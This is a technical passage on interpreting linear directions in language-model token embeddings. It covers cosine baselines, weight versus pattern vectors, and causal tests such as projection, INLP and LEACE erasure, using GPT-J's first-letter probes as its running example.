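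Ranking tokens by cosine similarity gives a best match even for a meaningless direction. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for GPT-J, where d = 4096. If the cosines for 50,000 tokens were random draws from a bell curve, the largest would be a little over four standard deviations above the average, so the best match for a random direction would have a cosine of nearly 0.07.

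| Model | Dimensions | Standard deviation | Largest of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-8M | 256 | 0.063 | 0.26 |
| Smallest GPT-2 | 768 | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| GPT-J | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.07 |

A cosine of 0.15 would therefore be unusually high in GPT-J but ordinary for the top token in a list from the smallest GPT-2. The calculation assumes that the tokens' deviations from the mean are equally likely to point in any direction. Real embeddings vary more along some directions than others, so a better baseline is the largest cosine between the actual vocabulary and each of several hundred random directions.

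The cosine expected by chance is higher still for tokens the probe was trained on, because its direction is fitted to them. Even if the embeddings were random, the sum of the 78 X tokens' deviations would have a cosine of about 1/√78, or 0.11, with each deviation. So only the cosines of held-out tokens can be compared with 0.07.

Cosines between two tokens need a different calibration because of the mean embedding. Write two tokens as m + a and m + b, where m is the mean and a and b are the deviations. Assume that a, b and m are all at right angles to one another and that both deviations have the average length. The dot product of the tokens is then just ‖m‖², and their cosine is

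1.7158² / (1.7158² + 1.0028²) = 2.944 / 3.950 ≈ 0.75

Two unrelated GPT-J tokens have a raw cosine of about 0.75, and subtracting the mean embedding m reduces it to 0. Whether their deviations from the mean are at right angles matters for a particular pair, but hardly for the average. The deviations sum to zero, so the average dot product over all pairs of tokens is exactly ‖m‖² however the deviations are arranged.

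If the deviations themselves have cosine c, the raw cosine is about 0.745 + 0.255c.

| Cosine of the deviations | Raw cosine |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 |
| −0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 |

Two tokens with exactly opposite deviations would still have a raw cosine of 0.49, which a reader used to other models might mistake for a close relationship. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles and found an average cosine of 0.484 at the embedding layer of GPT-2, 0.130 for word2vec and 0.104 for GloVe. These figures are not strictly comparable with the GPT-J estimate, because common words have more weight in their sample, while the GPT-J estimate weights every vocabulary entry equally.

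Subtracting the mean embedding barely changes how tokens rank by cosine with a probe direction, but it does change the cosine values. Raw embeddings are about twice as long as their deviations from the mean, so for a random direction the spread of cosines is about 0.008 with raw embeddings, compared with 0.016 after subtracting the mean. The raw cosines are also centered on an offset that could be positive or negative, so a raw cosine of zero has no special meaning.

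### Dominant coordinates

The dot product in a cosine adds up one term per coordinate, so a few coordinates with very large values can determine most of the total. Suppose vectors have 99 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 and a 100th coordinate that is always 20 or −20. The cosine of two vectors is then about 400/499, or 0.80, if their 100th coordinates have the same sign and about −0.80 if they don't, almost regardless of the other 99.

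Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity in the later layers of four language models, each with 768 coordinates. In XLNet, the most extreme case, a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of the average cosine at layer 11. To see whether such coordinates also control which pairs look similar, they recomputed the cosines without them and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. In XLNet's last layer, the cosines recomputed without one coordinate explained 2.8% of that variation.

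Their results for the embedding layer are much more reassuring.

| Model | Variation explained without the top coordinate | Without the top five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| BERT | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| XLNet | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| RoBERTa | 81.0% | 77.0% |

In three of the four models, removing the dominant coordinates leaves the similarities between token embeddings almost unchanged. RoBERTa is the exception, because one coordinate contributes 72.6% of its average cosine similarity. The study did not include GPT-J, so the same test is worth running before reading that model's directions, and it takes only minutes.

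GPT-2's result also shows why a large coordinate can be harmless. At the embedding layer, the three coordinates that contribute most to the average cosine account for about 16% of it, although they are only 0.4% of all coordinates. They add nearly the same amount to every pair's cosine, so they raise all cosines without reordering them. Subtracting the mean corrects a coordinate that is large and constant, but not one that varies widely from token to token.

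### Frequency

Frequency distorts cosines in a similar way, but its effect is usually spread over many coordinates. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) subtracted the mean from word2vec, GloVe and several other sets of word vectors. Much of the remaining length of most vectors lay in a few principal components, around 8 of 300 dimensions. The top two components visibly tracked word frequency.

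Even if a direction is almost perpendicular to frequency, its list can still be ordered mostly by frequency. For example, if 10% of the variance of GPT-J's deviations lay along a single frequency axis, and a probe direction had a cosine of only 0.1 with that axis (an angle of 84 degrees), frequency would give the cosines in the list a standard deviation of 0.1 × √0.1, or 0.032. The other 4,095 dimensions together would contribute a standard deviation of about 0.015. Frequency would therefore account for more than 80% of the variance in the list, and the top might consist mostly of common words, or mostly of rare ones, whatever the probe's label.

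The simplest check is to correlate the tokens' cosines with their log frequency. If the correlation is high, ranking the tokens by cosine within bands of similar frequency shows whether the order still follows the intended property.

### Corrections and what they lose

| Correction | What it removes | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | The offset that all tokens share | Very little, unless the mean comes from an unsuitable set of tokens |
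| Standardise each coordinate | The dominance of coordinates with a large mean or variance | Relative sizes, since it also magnifies coordinates in which tokens barely differ |
| Remove the top principal components | Dominant directions, often including frequency | Any property that lies along them |
| Compare ranks of coordinates | The influence of extreme values | Differences in size, and the link to the probe's weighted sum |

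Subtracting the mean of only the animal tokens also removes what animals have in common, so the mean should come from the whole vocabulary.

Standardising subtracts the mean and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the four corrections by how well cosines agreed with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising did best, improving on the original vectors everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Early layers are nearest to the token embeddings, so the benefit for a token-embedding probe may be small. Subtracting the mean alone helped most models but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates vary enormously.

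If the tokens are standardised, the probe direction must change too. Each weight wᵢ becomes wᵢσᵢ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i. The probe's scores then shift only by a constant, but the cosines differ, and the order of the list may change. Using the old weights on the standardised vectors doesn't reproduce the old scores or give meaningful new ones.

Mu and Viswanath's method subtracts the mean and removes the top D principal components, where D is about 1% of the number of dimensions. They removed three components from word2vec and two from GloVe. On seven sets of human similarity ratings, every word2vec score rose, and so did six of the seven GloVe scores. GloVe fell from 76.96 to 74.36 on RG65, which has only 65 word pairs. The paper's claim of improvement across all seven sets is therefore slightly too strong. In tests of sorting words into categories, word2vec gained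 up to 9.7 points, while GloVe did not change on two of the three datasets.

The rule would remove 41 components from GPT-J's embeddings, which means extrapolating from vectors with a few hundred dimensions. The mean of GPT-J's embeddings is also relatively longer, at about 86% of the length of a typical vector, compared with between a sixth and a half for the word vectors that Mu and Viswanath studied. Timkey and van Schijndel found the method sensitive to D, the number of components removed. In RoBERTa's last layer, removing one component worked better than removing seven, and in GPT-2's last layer, no choice of D helped significantly.

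Removing components can also delete the property under study. Kozlowski and colleagues found that evaluation, from bad to good, is the main component of people's judgements and of the corresponding axes in Gemma 3's embeddings. If a top principal component of the vocabulary carried some of this evaluation, deleting it would weaken a valence direction. Before removing components, one can compute the share of the probe direction's squared length that lies in them. A share of 2% means removal will barely change the direction, while at 40% the corrected list describes a substantially different direction.

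Spearman's correlation replaces each coordinate by its rank within the vector and correlates the ranks of the two vectors, so it needs no statistics from the vocabulary. The vectors (10, 1, 2, 3) and (10, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.96 because both have a large first coordinate, but their rank correlation is 0.2. In Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison, rank correlation did better than raw cosine at every layer of every model, though often worse than the methods that use the mean. A rank correlation with the weight vector doesn't correspond to any probe score, so it suits comparisons between tokens better than comparisons with a direction.

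### Weights and patterns

A clean list for a well-calibrated direction shows that the weights detect a property, but not how the property appears in the embeddings. For example, it doesn't show that a plural token differs from a singular one by a step along w. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why. Brain researchers often took a large classifier weight at a sensor as a sign that the sensor picked up the activity of interest, but a weight can also be large because the sensor measures noise that the classifier has to cancel.

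In their simplest case, one feature is the signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. The best classifier is x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1), although x₂ contains no signal.

Let s be 1 for plural tokens and −1 for singular ones, and let d be 2 for common tokens and −2 for rare ones.

| Token | Embedding | w·x | Cosine with the weights (1, −1) | Cosine with the pattern (1, 0) |
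|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, common | (3, 2) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Plural, rare | (−1, −2) | 1 | 0.32 | −0.45 |
| Singular, common | (1, 2) | −1 | −0.32 | 0.45 |
| Singular, rare | (−3, −2) | −1 | −0.20 | −0.83 |

Going from singular to plural at the same frequency changes the embedding by (2, 0), so the pattern of the property is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the weight vector. The weight vector ranks every plural above every singular, but the pattern ranks common singulars above rare plurals. The weight vector is therefore the right direction for sorting tokens, while the pattern describes how the property changes an embedding.

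Haufe and colleagues also give a case in which the uninformative feature, x₂, gets the larger weight. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the average of x₁ differs between the classes, and the two features are negatively correlated within each class. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2). With these weights, the classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone.

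The pattern can be recovered from the weights with a covariance correction, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* writes out in its general form. For a single direction it is

a = Σw / (w·Σw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. In the plural example, the variances of the two features are 5 and 4 and their covariance is 4, so

Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0)

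and w·Σw is 1, which gives the pattern (1, 0). Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. The correction uses the score and not the true label, as *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* points out for a model that predicts people's ages from brain connections. A researcher with 2,000 labelled tokens can therefore compute it over the whole vocabulary.

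For ridge regression the correction gives a familiar answer. Rearranging its exact solution, in which C is the covariance matrix and c is proportional to the class-mean difference, gives

Cw = c − αw

Without a penalty, the pattern has exactly the same direction as the class-mean difference, and with a small penalty the two directions are close. The correction is mainly useful for someone who has only the trained weights, because someone who used the class-mean difference from the start already has the pattern.

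The correction doesn't remove confounds. If the plural tokens in the sample are more common than the singular ones, the pattern partly reflects token frequency, as the class-mean difference does, so matching the classes is still necessary.

### Comparing two directions

Researchers also compare directions with one another, for instance to test whether formality and complexity are the same property in the embeddings. The result depends on whether they compare the probes' weights or their patterns. Suppose an embedding has three coordinates, x₁ = s + d, x₂ = t + d and x₃ = d, where s is formality, t is plurality, d is frequency and all three are unrelated. The weights are (1, 0, −1) for formality and (0, 1, −1) for plurality. Their cosine is 0.5, only because both probes subtract x₃ to remove frequency. The patterns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their cosine is 0.

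A high cosine between two properties' patterns means that the properties change embeddings in similar ways. The cosine between one probe's weights and another property's pattern indicates whether tokens that gain the second property will also score higher on the first probe. The cosine between the formality weights and the frequency pattern (1, 1, 1) is 0, so frequency does not affect the formality score.

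The chance level for GPT-J is again about 0.016, but the highest cosine to expect is well below 1 because each estimated direction contains noise. In the example of 100 animal tokens with a shared component of length 0.1, their average also contains noise of length about 0.1. Averaging 100 other animal tokens would give a second estimate of the same direction with its own noise, and the cosine between the two estimates would be only about 0.5.

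Noise in the estimated directions limits how high the cosine between two properties can be. To measure this limit, one can split each property's labelled tokens into two halves, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine between them. If this split-half cosine is r₁ for one property and r₂ for the other, dividing the cosine between the two properties by √(r₁r₂) corrects for the noise, provided that all the directions come from equally large samples that don't overlap. For example, if both split-half cosines are 0.4, a cosine of 0.2 between the properties becomes 0.5.

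Directions for a set of exclusive classes also tend to point slightly away from one another. If 26 letter classes were equally large, their averages, measured from the overall mean, would add up to zero. Each average would cancel the sum of the other 25, so if the averages were equally long, the cosines between them would average −1/25, or −0.04. That is about two and a half times the standard deviation for random directions, but it follows from the arithmetic and doesn't mean that S and T are opposites in GPT-J. It may partly explain why MW and JB found that most tokens have a positive cosine with only one of the 26 first-letter probe vectors.

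### The class word's own vector

The vocabulary usually contains a word for the property itself, such as " animal" or " joy", and its embedding could serve as a direction without any training. Saurez and colleagues propose taking directions from class names, based on what they call the self-reference property. They argue that parts of a language model communicate through linear steps, so a feature that passes through such a step must lie in the same subspace in every context. Because the token "France" expresses the feature France most plainly, they conclude that its vector is proportional to the feature's direction.

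The vector of an ordinary word cannot be strictly proportional to the direction for every feature the word has. "France", for example, is a country, a place in Europe, a capitalised word and a fairly common one. The same paper also describes a token's output vector as a sum of several feature directions, which fits ordinary words better. To allow for this, its method subtracts the average over all class names, which removes what the names share, such as being a country.

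The main test compared the vector of each class name with descriptions that avoid the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" for France. For each attention head in LLaMA3-8B, the researchers checked whether the name was closer by cosine to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes. Their chart shows that this held in 97.6% of heads for animals, 91.5% for countries, 89.6% for emotions and 86.0% for cartoon characters, though the text gives a range of 89.6% to 98.6%, which doesn't match. If the names and descriptions were unrelated, about half of the heads should pass. The result supports the claim that a class name is closer to its own class than to others, which is weaker than proportionality, and the share of heads doesn't show how much closer it is.

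These tests used the outputs of attention heads, which the model computes from the text it has read, not rows of the embedding matrix. The idea may still carry over, but a single row is a noisy direction. Under the same assumptions as before, with a shared animal component of length 0.1, the row for " animal" would have a cosine of about 0.01 with another animal token, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.016 for cosines between unrelated tokens. Ranking tokens by their cosine with that row would give an AUC of about 0.67, compared with more than 0.99 for the average of 100 animals. If the class name had an unusually large component, say 0.3, the AUC would rise to about 0.91. The proposal therefore depends on class names being much better examples of their class than ordinary members.

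Some class names are not examples of their class. The word " verb" is a noun that appears mostly in texts about grammar, so there is little reason to expect its row to lie near those of " swim" and " bake". For the spelling class "starts with S", the best available name is the token "S", which also stands for a clothing size and a compass point. Other names have two senses. When Saurez and colleagues mixed descriptions of fruits and companies, a single "Apple" vector for both gave 69% accuracy, while separate vectors for the fruit and the company gave 65.7%, so the single vector evidently carries both meanings.

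For token embeddings, reading a direction by cosine similarity is best treated as a quick check on a probe. To check an animal probe, one subtracts the mean embedding from the row for " animal", computes the cosine between the result and the probe's pattern, and compares it with the cosines for a few hundred nouns of similar frequency. If " animal" ranks near the top even though the probe never trained on it, the direction's label has some independent support.

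## Testing whether the model uses a direction

Cosine rankings show which embeddings align most closely with a direction, but only an intervention can show whether later layers use it. The results of an intervention are easy to misread. Editing an embedding can have no effect even when the model uses the information, and it can have a large effect for reasons unrelated to the property.

### Why a single edit can mislead

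In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found that a probe can detect information in a layer that the model doesn't use there. They trained a linear probe on the representations that BERT passes to its word-prediction layer. The probe detected whether a word starts a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. After they removed this information from the representations, BERT predicted the right word 94.2% of the time, compared with 94.0% before. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and that the information simply remains at the end.

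How closely a feature aligns with a probe is also a poor guide to how much it influences the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split hidden states into many separate features and removed the 16 that aligned best with a probe for truth. Removing them changed the probe's score more than removing features that the model also used, but changed the model's answers far less.

*Refit the Probe* gives a two-coordinate example of the opposite mistake. Suppose a hidden state stores a yes-or-no label y twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second coordinate just as accurately. If the model reads the second coordinate, the deletion doesn't change its output, even though the model depends on y. If the model reads the first, the deletion ruins its output, even though the hidden state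 still contains y. In the paper's tests on small models, a probe refitted after the edit recovered the original accuracy in every case, for example reaching 0.988 compared with 0.987 before the edit.

A token embedding always encodes properties such as spelling in a second, indirect way, because the whole vector identifies the token. Two GPT-J tokens whose deviations from the mean are at right angles lie about 1.4 apart. If a researcher moves the embedding of " peace" by 0.3, it is still much closer to its old position than to a typical other token, so later layers can identify the token and retrieve whatever letter they associate with it.

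### Moving a token away from its first letter

MW and JB tested the first-letter directions of GPT-J by subtracting them from token embeddings. Let w be the probe vector for the token's own first letter and x_par the part of the embedding x that lies along w:

x_par = (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

The edit replaces x with x − k·x_par, where x_par is the component of x along the probe direction w. This changes w·x to (1 − k)(w·x), so k = 1 sets it to zero (a projection), k = 2 reverses its sign (a reflection), and larger values move the token further to the other side. The edited vector was then inserted into a prompt that states the first letters of " heaven" and " same" and asks for the first letter of the edited token.

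The table compares GPT-J's errors with those of the rule that picks the letter whose probe vector has the highest cosine with the embedding. The rule's figures cover all 46,893 alphabetic tokens, and GPT-J's figures for the edits come from samples of just over 1,000.

| k | Effect on w·x | Rule wrong | GPT-J wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.3% | about 3.3% |
| 1 | becomes 0 | 25.6% | about 5.5% |
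| 2 | changes sign | 97.5% | 25.2% |

After the projection, GPT-J still names the right letter for about 94.5% of tokens, only about two percentage points less than before.

That is weaker evidence against the direction than it seems, because a typical token has slightly negative cosines with the probe vectors for letters other than its first. A token that begins with P is therefore still further along the P direction, even with its P component set to zero, than a typical token that begins with another letter. This is also why the highest-cosine rule, which uses only these directions, still works for three quarters of tokens after the projection. To move a token to the average position along w, one would subtract the w component of its deviation from the mean instead of the w component of the whole vector.

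The projection rules out the possibility that GPT-J applies these trained classifiers unchanged. All 26 probes have a negative bias, so each would reject a token with w·x = 0, and GPT-J would have failed on every projected token.

The reflection is more damaging. Of the 265 wrong answers among 1,052 tokens, 91% named another letter of the same token, most often the second. A seven-letter token has at most six other letters, so a wrong letter picked with equal probability from the remaining 25 would be one of them at most 24% of the time. Picking common letters more often would still give a rate far below 91%. Weakening the first-letter component seems to let the components for later letters determine the answer, which fits the earlier finding that these probe vectors also respond to letters further along in the token.

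Most tokens need a k larger than 2 to change GPT-J's answer. The answer for " neg" changes from N to E at k = 5, for " administration" from A to D at k = 11, and for " car" from C to R at k = 17. MW and JB tried twelve values up to 29 and noted the first that produced a wrong letter. The new answer was the token's second letter in 41.7% of cases, its third in 24.3%, and a letter that the token doesn't contain in 13.7%. For some tokens, such as " contact", the answer never changed. The highest-cosine rule first gives a wrong letter at k = 1.137 on average, and GPT-J does so at values about four times as large. MW and JB conclude that cosines with the probe vectors are a major factor in how GPT-J predicts first letters, but that other mechanisms must contribute.

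Part of the spread may come from measuring the edit by k. A token moves by k times the length of x_par, which differs from token to token. If that length is 0.1, k = 5 moves the token by 0.5, but if it is 0.02, even k = 29 moves it by only 0.58. If w·x is negative at the start, any k above 1 moves the token towards its own letter. So tokens such as " contact" may have a second source of first-letter information, as MW and JB propose, or they may hardly have moved. Plotting the errors against distance instead of k would distinguish the two explanations.

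### Moving a token towards another letter

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to change the output. MW and JB took 100 random tokens, chose three wrong letters for each, and added 0.005 times the letter's probe vector to the embedding. GPT-J output the added letter in about 94% of the 300 trials. In all 18 failures it output the original letter, and 16 of them involved Q, X, Y or Z, whose probe vectors are the shortest. For example, the vector for X has length 86.95, so adding 0.005 times it moves a token by only 0.43. After they rescaled all the vectors to a common length of 121.05, so that each addition moved a token by 0.61, the success rate rose to 98%.

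The length of the added vector matters a great deal. The token's deviation from the mean has a length of about 1, and the third column of the table assumes that the added vector is at right angles to it.

| Coefficient | Length added | Distance from the mean | GPT-J names the added letter | GPT-J's definition of the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.30 | 1.05 | almost never | accurate |
| 0.005 | 0.61 | 1.17 | 98% | often drifts |
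| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.57 | about 100% | mostly wrong |

MW and JB measured similar distances, roughly 1.5 to 1.7, for the largest coefficient. No original GPT-J token lies further than 1.31 from the mean, so at 0.01 the later layers receive vectors unlike any in training.

The last column comes from a prompt for a typical definition of the word. At 0.005, " neighbour" with an added S was still recognisably defined as someone who lives near you, but "artisan" with an added V was defined as someone who works in the fields. At 0.01, GPT-J's definition of " evidence" was a person outside a family, clan or tribe, and its definition of " bare" was making a hole in the ground.

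The additions succeed where the projection fails, which can happen if the model draws on several sources. A strong enough signal in one source can outweigh the rest, while removing that source leaves the others in place. The additions are good evidence that something in GPT-J uses the first-letter directions, but no evidence that GPT-J depends on them.

### Generic definitions and the random direction

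Subtracting a direction also produces the strange definitions. With the H direction, GPT-J stops naming H as the first letter of " hatred" at k = 2. Its definition stays correct up to k = 10, becomes circular at k = 20 ("a feeling of hatred"), and by k = 40 describes a person who doesn't belong to a particular group. MW and JB tested 189 tokens this way and found that GPT-J almost always stopped giving the correct first letter at a smaller k than it lost the meaning. But they had chosen whole words for which GPT-J's first wrong answer was the second letter, so the sample favours tokens on which the edit worked cleanly.

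The definitions often include phrases such as "a person who is a member of a group", and small round objects and holes are also common. MW and JB got the same definitions when they pushed tokens far enough in random directions, so the effect has nothing to do with letters. GPT-J also defines " SolidGoldMagikarp" and most of the other glitch tokens near the mean as a member of a group.

*Mapping the semantic void* attributes the effect to distance from the mean. That cannot be the whole explanation, because random points at distance 1, where the real tokens lie, also get mostly definitions about group membership. How much of a token's original deviation from the mean remains probably matters too. A token pushed by 0.61 still has a cosine of about 0.86 with its original deviation, and one pushed by 1.21 has a cosine of 0.64, whereas a random point has a cosine of about 0 with any real token's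 deviation. The prompt's wording also matters, since points very near the mean come out as "to be" or "to become" instead when the prompt begins "According to the dictionary". The generic answers look like GPT-J's default completion of a definition when the vector provides little information.

An edit along w changes the token's position in that direction and also moves the token away from where training put it. To separate these effects, one compares x + δw/‖w‖ with x + δr, where δ is the distance moved in both edits and r is a random vector of length 1. In GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, r has a cosine of about 0.016 with w, so a random push of 0.61 moves the token only about 0.01 along the letter direction. The random push still takes the token almost exactly as far from the mean as the w edit does. Any errors the w edit causes beyond those from the random edit are due to the direction.

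The control must move embeddings as far as removing the probe directions does, rather than remove the same number of directions, k. Projecting out a random direction moves a GPT-J embedding of length 2 by only about 0.03 (2 × 0.016), so nearly any probe direction would look important by comparison. The control also needs many random directions to show how much the result varies by chance.

The random-push control adds little for the additions, because a random push is unlikely to produce one chosen letter out of 26 in 98% of trials. It matters more for the push-backs at k = 20, where a wrong letter could be the result of damage. The pattern of wrong letters is some evidence against that explanation, but the random push would show how many errors to expect from damage alone.

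A control edit that leaves the behaviour unchanged is convincing only if it changed the model in some other way. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction from a language model's hidden states at all 80 layers, because later layers can rebuild what an edit at one layer removes. In one half of the test, this reduced an unwanted behaviour from 21 of 50 responses to 9. Removing a random direction preserved the behaviour but changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses, so the random edit did affect the output. *Refit the Probe* uses a stricter control, comparing the probe direction with random directions along which the vectors vary about as much as they do along it. For GPT-J, subtracting the Q direction from a P token would serve a similar purpose.

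Testing several strengths can reveal that a direction has the opposite effect from the one expected. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used a probe to read from a small model's hidden states whether a name had already occurred in the text, and tested whether the probe's direction caused the model's wrong choices. If it did, removing it should have raised accuracy. Subtracting half, one, two and four times the component instead lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29.7%, 29.0%, 27.0% and 23.0%, while random directions left it roughly unchanged.

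### Conflicting tests of token length

The evidence on the token-length direction is informal and contradictory. The language model Pythia-70m tends to break lines so that they stay about as long as the lines before. A reader of *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* expected this to depend on the length direction, but found that removing the direction from the embeddings or adding more of it made little difference. Neel Nanda, who set the exercise, replied that in the model he was studying, editing the direction mattered a lot for ending lines after 80 characters. Both wondered whether there might be several length directions. Neither gave figures in the exchange.

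A difference between the two tasks may also explain the conflict. To keep lines equally long, the model has to compare the current line with earlier ones. Adding the same vector to every token would make each token appear longer by the same amount, so lines with the same number of tokens would lengthen equally and the comparison would barely change. Removing the direction makes all tokens look equally long, but a model that in effect counts tokens would still break its lines in roughly the right places. Stopping after 80 characters requires an absolute count, which both edits would disrupt. Adding the direction only to the current line's tokens would test this explanation, since the model should then break that line too early.

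Refitting the length regression after the removal would test the other idea, that token length can be read from several directions. If the refitted regression still predicts length, the first edit removed only one of them.

### Removing every linear trace

Projection along one probe vector usually leaves other directions from which a linear probe can read the same property. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed repeating it, a method known as iterative nullspace projection or INLP:

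1. Train a linear classifier for the property.
2. Project all vectors onto the space at right angles to its weights.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, project again, and continue until no classifier beats always guessing the most common class.

"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) applies iterative nullspace projection to GloVe vectors of words with a strong male or female association. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict gender and removes the direction it uses. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, as expected, because the words were chosen by their position along "he" minus "she". After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%.

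In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove a property and then measured how much worse BERT predicted words. Removing detailed part-of-speech tags cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%. As a second check, they gave BERT the correct tags as extra input and retrained the prediction layer, which restored accuracy to 92.7%. One problem is that INLP removed 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) replicated the experiment. This time INLP had to remove 765 dimensions, and removing as many random directions reduced accuracy more than removing the tags did.

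*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing a single direction, the difference between the class means, erased gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. *LEACE* (2023) explained why by proving that a property is linearly removed exactly when all classes have the same mean vector. No linear classifier can then get a lower expected log loss than one that ignores the vector. This is because the average of a linear score over a class equals the score of the class's mean vector, so equal means give equal average scores.

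The method of the same name does this with the smallest possible average change to the vectors. For two classes, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − m) / (w·d)] d

where m is the overall mean, d is the class-mean difference and w = C⁻¹d is the direction of unpenalised regression, with C the covariance matrix. It measures the property with the probe's weights and subtracts it along the pattern. The plural example from the discussion of weights and patterns, with weights (1, −1) and pattern (1, 0), shows the difference from a plain projection.

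| Token | Embedding | Projected along the weights | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, common | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2, 2) |
| Singular, common | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| Plural, rare | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−2, −2) |
| Singular, rare | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (−2, −2) |

After the projection, the plural tokens average (0.5, 0.5) and the singular ones (−0.5, −0.5), so a refitted probe can still classify three of the four tokens correctly. LEACE makes each word's singular and plural coincide and preserves the difference between common and rare words. Projecting along the pattern also makes the class means equal, but it changes the vectors five times as much as LEACE does, measured by mean squared distance.

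How important grammar appears depends heavily on the method. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in the replication by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets. Accuracy was 94.1% before any edit.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
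| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With the two gentler methods, removing the property always does more damage than removing random directions, so BERT uses grammar here. The damage is much smaller than the INLP figures suggest.

*LEACE* also removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The loss of Pythia 12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a model that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only grammar should still do better than 2.66, so part of the rise probably comes from the removal producing hidden states unlike those in training.

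This erasure has limits even in linear terms. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal class means do not force a linear score's AUC to 0.5. If one class scores −2, 1 and 1 and the other always scores 0, both average 0, but the AUC is 0.67. Ravfogel and colleagues also warned that erasing a property across a whole set can leave it readable within part of the set. For example, first letters might be unreadable over the whole vocabulary but readable among capitalised tokens. The class means are also equal only for the tokens used to compute them, which matters for rare letters such as X.

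*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a method that guarantees non-linear erasure under ideal conditions, namely perfect reconstruction of the vectors and complete independence from the property. For a fixed vocabulary, complete independence is impossible without merging tokens, because a lookup table could still recover the first letter of any token with a unique vector. A language model can learn such a table in training.

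The newer tests therefore measure how much accuracy a model loses when a property is no longer linearly readable. On two artificial tasks that require a model to track a running result, *Refit the Probe* found that deleting the single probe direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the subspace found by INLP reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by under 4%. In one training run of the tenth combination, however, the model still solved the task even though a new probe performed at chance. The erasure was also incomplete in most of the larger, pretrained models.

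In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), Suslik, Shafran and Geva edited embeddings to make models lose knowledge of a subject such as Harry Potter. They subtracted subject-related directions from at most 0.14% of the vocabulary and tested the models on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still answered 45.8% correctly, compared with 69.6% when they replaced the same embeddings with a mean embedding. The replacement removed everything specific to those tokens but had less effect than subtracting the subject-related directions, probably because they often subtracted more than the whole component, as k above 1 does in GPT-J. Editing the feed-forward parts of the layers as well lowered the score from 45.8% to 29.1%, so much of the knowledge lies outside the embedding matrix.

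The same approach would improve the first-letter test on GPT-J. The 26 letter classes have at most 25 independent mean differences, so LEACE could make every first letter unreadable to a linear probe by removing 25 of 4,096 dimensions, with the same map applied to all tokens. The control would be to remove 25 random dimensions, and the definition prompt could be used to check for damage. If GPT-J still named about 96% of first letters correctly, it would be getting them from the identity of the token or from a non-linear code. A clear drop beyond the control would be evidence that it relies on the linear code.

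## What one embedding space cannot show

Interventions can show whether a model uses a direction, but other limits remain. A token's embedding is the same in every text, its coordinates are partly arbitrary, and it belongs to one model. Better labels and controls don't remove these limits, although some matter less in practice than in theory.

### One vector for every sense

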